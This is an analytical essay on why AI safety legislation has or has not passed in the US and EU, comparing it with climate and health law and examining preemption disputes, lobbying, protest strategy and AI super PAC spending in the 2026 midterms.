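The largest federal climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed when the parties were about as far apart as they had ever been. It provided around $370 billion for clean energy and related measures, mostly through tax credits. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Democrats passed it through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve taxes and spending by simple majority, and Vice President Kamala Harris cast the tie-breaking vote.

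Biden's clean-energy credits survived intact for less than three years. In July 2025 the Republicans used the same procedure that had created them to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill, which rolled them back along with much else (Lee 2026, *Political Leverage and Legislative Strategy*). Some House Republicans whose districts had gained factories from the credits had asked their leaders in 2024 not to repeal them all. But the leaders put Trump's whole domestic agenda into one bill and made the vote a test of loyalty to him, and only two House Republicans voted against it. Buyers of electric cars lost their credit within months and wind and solar developers faced early deadlines, but nuclear power and battery storage kept most of their support.

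Other countries and states have had mixed results. Australia's Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and its conservative successor abolished it in 2014. California passed its main climate law in 2006 with almost no Republican votes in the legislature, although a Republican governor signed it. That law has lasted, as voters refused to suspend it in 2010 and legislators have since extended the carbon market created under it. The obvious reason is that Democrats have kept control of the legislature.

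Polarised issues, then, tend to get laws in bursts, when one side wins, and the other side may undo them later. Whether that is good enough depends on the problem. A wind farm built with a tax credit keeps working after Congress abolishes the credit, but a rule that makes developers test AI models doesn't protect anyone from models released after its repeal. AI policy may therefore need to be more durable than climate policy.

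AI rules are also harder to pass through reconciliation, which is meant for taxes and spending. The Senate can strike out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Democrats could probably use reconciliation to fund safety research or tax data centres, but a requirement that companies report dangerous incidents would almost certainly need 60 Senate votes, or 67 to override a hostile president's veto.

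### Does the comparison depend on American politics?

A common objection to the climate comparison is that it uses one country's political divisions to explain a global problem. The United States produces about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Most governments accept the science, and in many countries the main parties agree on the need to act. Global emissions from fossil fuels have nevertheless risen by more than 60% since 1990. Cheap coal and the difficulty of getting nearly 200 countries to share the cost of cutting emissions explain much of that rise, and would have done so even if Republicans and Democrats had agreed about climate change.

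In Britain, consensus produced a climate law. Only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set binding targets for cutting emissions. British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, although coal had begun to decline long before the Act. The consensus had broken down by October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. By then the Act had lasted 17 years, far longer than Biden's tax credits.

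The objection is right about climate change but weaker for AI. Most of the companies that build the most capable systems are American, so a deadlocked Congress leaves a much larger share of the problem unregulated than it does with emissions. AI also has no obvious equivalent of cheap solar panels, which German subsidies and Chinese factories made available to everyone, including Americans whose government had done little. Gridlock in Congress will matter less if AI safety methods turn out to be cheap and companies adopt them unprompted, but if the methods are expensive, somebody will have to make companies use them.

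Premise 3 leaves out treaties, which have a mixed record. Presidents can join some agreements without the Senate, but their successors can then leave just as easily. Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement, Trump took it out, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office. A treaty that two-thirds of the Senate has approved is politically harder to leave, and polarisation doesn't always prevent one. In September 2022, a month after the party-line vote on the Inflation Reduction Act, the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an international agreement to phase down HFCs. American chemical manufacturers supported it because they already sold the substitutes.

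### Health care and privacy

A law on a bitterly polarised issue can pass and last. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans, became law without any Republican votes. In 2017 the Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the White House, and made repeal their first priority. Their last attempt in the Senate failed by 49 votes to 51 when three of their own senators opposed it. They later abolished the penalty for going uninsured, but most of the law remained.

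Lee notes that three Republican senators also voted against the 2025 law that cut the clean-energy credits. That bill passed because the party had 53 seats, one more than in 2017. A single seat can therefore decide whether a law that only one party supports survives. The Affordable Care Act also had protection that the clean-energy credits mostly lacked, because millions of people would have noticed losing their insurance. An AI safety law would have little of that protection, since nobody can point to a disaster it prevented.

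On data privacy, by contrast, the parties largely agree, yet Congress has still failed to act. In a 2023 Pew survey, about 7 in 10 Republicans and nearly 8 in 10 Democrats wanted more regulation of what companies do with people's data. In July 2022 a House committee approved a comprehensive privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it would override California's stronger privacy law, and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the relevant Senate committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Another bipartisan bill failed in 2024, when House Republican leaders opposed it and the House committee cancelled its vote.

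## What happened to AI bills in the United States and Europe

By December 2026 California and New York had laws on the most capable AI models, and Congress had passed none. This seems to fit premise 4, that AI risk follows the same rule as other polarised issues. Democrats run both states, while a bill in Congress usually needs votes from both parties. But most opponents of these bills objected to something in the text, and some belonged to the sponsor's own party.

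### California and New York

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over a disaster. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and in August the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Between them, they argued that the bill would drive companies out of California, that it would make developers liable for what strangers did with open models, and that Congress should set safety rules instead. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered the largest models no matter how people used them, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

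A Democratic governor vetoed a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed, so rivalry between the parties cannot explain the veto. Nancy Pelosi, a fellow Democrat, had also opposed the bill.

A year later Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits or a means of shutting a model down. The bill largely followed a report by a group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto. Anthropic endorsed it, while trade groups still objected to states making their own rules. The final vote in the state Senate was 29 to 8. The chamber had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, so this looks close to a party-line vote.

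The two bills come close to a controlled comparison. They had the same sponsor, governor and party in charge, but the second was milder, and Newsom signed it after vetoing the first. However, Congress tried to ban state AI laws between the two decisions, which may have made a Democratic governor keener to sign one. Newsom has since gone further. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that he recently signed one law under which independent organisations will assess new frontier models and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law includes the "kill switch" from SB 1047.

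New York's RAISE Act had support from both parties, passing the state Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 in June 2025. The original text would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, saying it would push AI business out of the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The bill was weakened despite its bipartisan support, and the pressure came from industry rather than from partisan opposition.

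### Attempts to override state laws

The clearest case of party rivalry in Congress dates from 2024, when AI was still a minor issue. Several AI bills had broad support in both parties, including one to establish the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, in law. Axios (2024) reported that a few Republican senators kept these bills out of larger ones that had to pass. One was Ted Cruz, who saw them as an extension of the Biden administration and the Democrats' approach to regulation. Industry supported the bills, so its money does not explain their failure. Cruz may also have disliked the policy itself. But the Trump administration kept the institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by 2026 a Republican congressman was proposing to establish it in law.

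In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed this moratorium as part of Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, reconciliation rules required the moratorium to have a link to the budget, so Cruz tied it to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios (2025) reports that this backfired when advocacy groups warned that states which regulated AI could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband money as well as of the $500 million set aside for AI.

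Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the moratorium's loudest critic in her party. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. The exemptions applied only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, as Axios (2025) reported, and critics thought this condition would undo them. Blackburn withdrew and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1.

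That result exaggerates how united the senators were. *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (Privacy Daily, 2025) reports that at least four Republicans had come out against the moratorium by the night before the vote. The Republicans held 53 seats, so those four and the 47 Democrats made a majority of 51. Once the moratorium's supporters had lost, they had little reason to keep voting for it. With only four Republicans opposed, a single Democratic defector could have produced a tie, and the amendment to remove the moratorium would have failed. Democratic unity, one of the things people mean by polarisation, therefore helped to save the state laws.

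The rebels objected mostly on policy grounds. The Markup (2025) lists their concerns as deepfake videos, threats to jobs and the rights of state governments. The moratorium's defeat was also a defeat for the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

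Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill wasn't the best place for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to a coalition that ranged from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders.

After the administration failed twice in Congress, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law this way, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued ever since. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

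The order may have had more effect in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law in its place. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. But Colorado's Democrats had doubts about the original law well before the lawsuits and had already postponed it. Trump's order is also easier to undo than a statute, because the next president can revoke it.

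### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Licensed auditors would have checked whether each company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though states could still have regulated their use.

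Nearly every organised group found something to oppose:

| Opponent | Stated objection |
| --- | --- |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group | It would turn the minimum set by states into a federal maximum |
| Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group | Its protections did not justify preemption, although its focus on catastrophic risk was welcome |
| NetChoice, a technology trade group | Audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets |
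| Leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions | It was a giveaway to the AI industry |
| Public Citizen, a consumer group | It provided no federal workforce to enforce the rules |
| Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman | Federal preemption was a "non-starter" |

Most of these objections come from Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which also said that the draft would not override recent state laws such as Illinois's. Trahan's office, however, wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, in a document described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it, so some of the opposition may have come from uncertainty about what the clause would do.

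Party rivalry played a part too. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms and signalled strong opposition, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But Democrats were in the minority and could not have kept the bill off the House floor by themselves. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical as well, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption clause too narrow.

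On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of companies:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- Companies with revenue above $50 million that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
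- Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must also let a licensed outside body assess continuously whether they are keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low.

An outside body that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full finding. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

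The preemption clause became narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for children. The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

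In November, after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan proposed another change, called floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only state laws weaker than itself. That would answer the main complaint from safety groups, but it would remove most of what the industry and the White House wanted from a federal law, which is a single set of rules. All bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again unless it passes before then. The revised version would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

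### Whether safety advocates cost the draft support

In *The Flood*, Leicht suggests that safety groups harmed the June draft by opposing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop preemption. Leicht says the advertisements ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He asks how many co-sponsors this frightened away, and how many sympathetic politicians rejected the draft because they trusted the safety groups' judgement. He concedes that the bill would very likely have failed anyway. He worries more that other politicians will now be afraid to propose compromises on AI safety.

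He also sets out the reply, which is that Democrats will lead technology regulation and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. A bill that satisfied only people worried about catastrophic risk would lose those allies and fail. The groups also expect public concern to keep growing, so they think a better offer will come. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, defends opposing the draft because of what it contained. He calls it the best federal framework yet for the most advanced AI, but thinks that, as written, its preemption would have made it do more harm than good.

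All six members who released the draft in June sponsored the July bill, so the advertisements did not drive off anyone who had already committed. Nobody else had joined them by September, but the list of sponsors cannot show who would have joined in a friendlier climate. Interviews with the offices that considered sponsoring the bill could show this.

Meanwhile, the bill's text changed in the direction critics wanted. The July bill had a narrower preemption clause, and Trahan's office says that independent safety organisations have endorsed it. The sponsors had released the June version as a draft to collect comments, so some change was likely anyway. Still, the opposition probably won concessions, though it may also have lost the bill some votes. If the bill had no realistic chance of passing in 2026, a better text in 2027 was worth losing a few co-sponsors. Leicht's criticism would be much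 stronger if the Democrats had lost the midterms.

### The Senate talks

In September a tougher bill briefly looked possible in the Senate. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse attributes this largely to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

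The negotiators wanted to give AI developers a "duty of care", which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the government would also gain the power to block the release of certain models, with federal courts involved. Cruz negotiated this even though he had resisted a law for a testing institute two years earlier. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

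Within a day, Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised concerns. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders their minimum terms. The groups wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further.

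By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and January. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays an account from unnamed sources that attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic. The company reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. If that is right, a company that campaigns for safety rules helped to delay a safety bill because it thought the bill too weak on disclosure and too strong on enforcement.

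### Rival explanations

At least five things could explain why Congress has not passed an AI safety law, and each leads to a different expectation for 2027.

| Main obstacle | What should happen in 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| Party rivalry before an election | Bills advance with their text unchanged, and Democrats who stayed away in June 2026 sponsor them |
| Disagreement over preemption | Bills advance only when that clause changes, and bills without one do better |
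| Industry money | Clauses that companies oppose disappear, and members who receive more of the money vote differently from similar colleagues |
| Low salience | Bills advance when public attention to AI rises, and stall when it falls |
| Ordinary slowness | AI bills advance about as often as other bills with similar sponsors |

The midterms are not a clean test of the first two, because Trahan began to rewrite the preemption clause just as the majority changed hands. If her bill advances, either change could be the reason. An experiment could separate them by showing legislators' staff the same bill with a Republican or a Democratic sponsor, and with a strict or a loose preemption clause, and comparing their reactions.

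On the evidence so far, the dispute over preemption explains more of these outcomes than anything else. It helped defeat the moratorium, the attempt to use the defence bill and the June draft, and it figured in the arguments about the Senate bill. It also divides each party, which is why it could defeat a Republican proposal in a Republican Senate. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that preemption cannot happen without support from both parties. Public opinion is harder to read. The Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the June draft, polled the sponsors' home districts and found that 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's were opposed. But the poll wording quoted by Gizmodo refers to efforts to "weaken" state laws on catastrophic risk, which few people would support.

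Preemption cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2024 bill to authorise the testing institute failed even though it did not override state laws. Party rivalry fits that failure better, and it also explains some of the Democrats' lack of enthusiasm in June 2026. It fits the Senate talks less well, because the negotiators came from both parties and their reported disagreements were about what the bill would do.

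Companies have had more success using money to weaken and block rules than to get the measures they want. Microsoft and Meta could not get the moratorium through the Senate, but lobbying probably contributed to the veto of SB 1047 and the smaller fines in New York. Companies also want different things. LaCasse notes that on 9 September 2026 OpenAI was urging members of Congress to pass a safety law immediately. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit well with the theory that money decides, because it gained emergency powers over companies between June and July. But companies may not have fought it hard yet, since a bill that never gets a vote does them little harm.

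Low public attention to AI might explain inaction before September 2026. After Coxon's warning spread, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until safeguards had passed. Public attention got senators to negotiate but did not settle their disagreements. However, three weeks is a short time to write a major law, so this is weak evidence that public attention doesn't matter.

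Congress is slow on nearly everything, and only a few in a hundred bills become law. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that on 21 July the House and Senate had 33 shared working days left in the year. It also notes that the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but never passed the House. A bill as complicated as the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would probably have run out of time even if everyone had supported it.

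Broadband Breakfast reported in September 2026 that 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. In a letter that month, ten House members from both parties counted "dozens" of bipartisan bills that committees had approved, perhaps because they used a broader definition. By either count, some AI bills had enough support to get through a committee but stalled before a floor vote, which party leaders schedule. Leaders may have been protecting Trump's position, avoiding a vote that would split their own members, or giving the time to other business. If other bills with similar support reached the floor that year, ordinary slowness would be a poor explanation for why these did not.

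So premise 4 is partly right. Polarisation in Congress has affected AI legislation too, and Democrats and Republicans have each held back AI bills at least partly for party reasons. But AI is not yet like climate change, where one party opposes nearly every serious proposal. The main dispute is over who should make the rules, and it divides both parties internally. Friendlier relations between the parties would help with the next bill, but would not settle how it should treat state law.

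### The European postponement

The European Union is a useful comparison because it weakened its AI rules with little conflict between parties. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act sets requirements, including risk management and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027.

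In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It said that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready, and that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive. Large companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause that summer, and the Trump administration was pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules. Civil society groups objected that the package would weaken people's rights.

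The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, had applied since August 2025 and stayed in place. The delay therefore mainly affects protection against present harms such as discrimination, and has less effect on protection against the loss of human control.

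Party polarisation seems to have played little part in the delay. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed its version of the delay by 569 votes to 45. The centre-right and the groups to its right hold only about 380 of the 720 seats, so well over 100 of those votes must have come from liberals and the left. Parties that had agreed on strict rules two years earlier agreed to postpone them, which suggests that consensus can make a law easier to weaken as well as to pass.

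Late standards and business pressure are both better explanations. The Commission proposed that the duties start soon after the standards were ready, with the later dates only as a deadline. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Unfinished standards did not require fixed dates, which suggests they were not the only reason for the choice, though legislators may have wanted to give companies a date they could plan for.

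## The case for confrontation

Europe's postponement went through with little public conflict, and companies got much of what they had asked for. Supporters of confrontation would expect this, because they think quiet politics favours whoever has the best lobbyists. They think people who want AI rules should pick a public fight with the companies and politicians who oppose them. If they are right, hostile argument could raise the chance of action even if it divides people.

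### How a fight could produce a law

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made the classic version of this argument by comparing politics to a fight that draws a crowd. The crowd far outnumbers the fighters, so the result depends on how many bystanders join in and which side they take. The stronger side therefore wants to keep the fight private, and the weaker side gains by making it public. A small non-profit will usually lose to an AI company's lobbyists in a committee room, but it might win in front of voters, most of whom already want rules for AI.

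For confrontation to produce a law, it has to attract people who were not paying attention and show them which candidates would regulate AI. Politicians who side with the industry must then lose votes, or fear that they will. One party may also come to "own" the issue, meaning that voters trust it more than its rival to handle it, and that party may pass a law when it governs.

There is decent evidence that conflict attracts attention. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience in Germany* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) compared survey answers from the days before and after climate protests, some of them confrontational. Across 24,535 observations, concern about climate change rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and no group became significantly less concerned. The effect is small, but there was no sign of the backlash that people who worry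 about polarisation would predict. However, people drawn into the AI debate by conflict may care more about electricity bills than about losing control of AI.

The value of a clear choice is more doubtful. In 1950 a committee of American political scientists chaired by Schattschneider wanted the parties to differ more, so that voters could hold them responsible. But a clear choice also shows voters where their party stands, which could lead some Republicans who now favour AI rules to oppose them. The parties in Congress still did not offer a clear choice in 2026. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

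Public attention seems to make siding with business politically riskier. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that managers usually got their way while voters ignored the subject, but lost much of this advantage once voters took an interest. Something similar may have happened in Texas. On 21 September 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican whose opponent blamed him for the rapid spread of data centres, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for them. Although he lost the election, the threat of losing appears to have swayed a politician from the party friendlier to the industry.

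Party ownership is the weakest part of the case. Patrick Egan found in *Partisan Priorities* (2013) that parties pass more laws and spend more money on the issues they own, but give less attention to what the public wants on them. The Democrats also don't own AI yet, since voters trusted the two parties about equally on it in September. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to split because many different types of Democrat won in November. Even a united party would face Trump's veto until January 2029. After their climate bill failed in 2010, the Democrats took 12 years to pass a large climate law. A similar delay on AI would be too long if dangerous AI arrives within a couple of years, but a law could still be in time if it arrives in the 2040s.

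### Extreme protest and radical flanks

Many activists think a movement benefits from a radical flank, a group whose demands or methods are more extreme than those of the rest. Experiments suggest that radicals damage their own reputation but can improve that of their moderate allies.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about either mild or extreme protests. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump, and the extreme protesters did things like blocking highways or vandalising property. In all six, extreme protest reduced support for the movement, and in five it also reduced support for the cause. People thought the extreme protesters had behaved immorally and so identified with them less. This happened largely regardless of their prior views on the issue.

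Two of the same researchers then studied how a radical group affects support for moderates in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group but different descriptions of a second group in the movement. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical demands without radical tactics had no such effect.

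A newer study, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), looked for the effect outside the laboratory. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the whole country heard about the protests, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. People who were warming to environmentalism might also have started noticing both organisations.

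None of these studies concerns AI, and how much moderates benefit depends on the public telling them apart from radicals. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that the public would, because few people know the field well, the protest groups and the policy organisations often share funders, and opponents would readily blame one for the other's behaviour. In the experiments, the researchers described the two groups separately. An experiment on AI could test Leicht's objection by telling only half the participants that the moderate and radical groups share a donor.

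### What the super PACs bought in 2026

The November midterms were the first American general election in which AI groups spent heavily, and the groups tried different strategies. By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Accelerationists spent $27.9 million of this, and safety advocates and left populists together spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

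The two largest networks, Leading the Future for the accelerationists and Public First for safety advocates, each supported candidates from both parties. Anthropic's gifts to Public First's non-profit arm had reached $40 million. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending at more than $50 million, which implies that Public First spent at least about $22 million. Both networks' adverts mostly avoided AI. Two left-populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, instead attacked candidates for their positions on AI or their ties to the industry. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on adverts against two Republican senators.

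The results below come from Gage.

| Network | Strategy | General election results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Support industry-friendly candidates in both parties | Won in safe seats and in one Florida district, lost its three main competitive races |
| Public First | Support candidates in both parties who favour safeguards | The four Democrats named won, and one of the five Republicans |
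| Guardrails Alliance | Punish candidates with industry ties | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Punish Republicans for their record on AI | All six targets lost |

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and a Democratic wave would have produced most of the results in this table even if nobody had mentioned AI. The table is therefore weak evidence that punishment worked or that bipartisanship failed. The 11 successful attacks targeted ten people, because both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. If each of those nine already had an 85% chance of losing, all nine would lose about 23% of the time even if the races were independent. Races in a wave are not independent, so a clean sweep was more likely than that. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the wave does not explain his loss.

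Party affiliation also explains Public First's record. In Florida's 25th district, it supported a Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. In this race, the Democratic wave favoured the accelerationists' candidate. Because the big networks' adverts rarely mentioned AI, Public First's defeats are weak evidence of whether Republicans can win by promising AI safety.

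The election also did not show that voters had beaten money, because the accelerationists' opponents outspent them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the next morning, compared with $28.3 million on the winning side. But cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, trying to save Husted, so the losing total is weak evidence about AI spending. Other rich donors also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, lists losses by Elon Musk's preferred candidate in Texas and by two billionaires who ran for office themselves.

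Estimates of how many people voted on AI depend on the question asked. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced how they voted for Congress. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres when the New York Times and Siena let voters name their most important issue in their own words. Both results can be true, because people will agree that something matters when a pollster suggests it. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war than AI.

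Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had "booster" ratings. This would matter if boosters were less common among Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts, but the article doesn't give that figure.

A better test would compare changes in the vote. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races aired adverts against technology companies or data centres. If those Democrats gained nine points on their party's previous result and similar Democrats without such adverts gained eight, the adverts would have been worth about one point, which is enough to decide a close race.

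### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a safely Democratic district. Semafor reported at the time that he was far from the lead when the attack began in November 2025, and that the publicity helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI says Bores was polling in single digits.

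Leading the Future later spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Three other AI groups, including Public First, spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). He came a close second in the Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres.

The accelerationists kept one advocate of AI rules out of office, but another won. Their attacks on an obscure candidate also made a private dispute public, which Schattschneider would advise the stronger side against. But the $19 million must have raised his profile too, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the attacks. Other legislators could see the race as a warning that sponsoring a safety bill may bring $8 million in hostile adverts, or as a sign that it may bring twice as much in friendly ones.

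Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, campaigned against AI super PACs and technology oligarchs and won his primary for the state Senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. His case suggests that politicians can confront the industry without confronting the other party.

### The votes on data centres

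*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on the day of the midterms, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Forty went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

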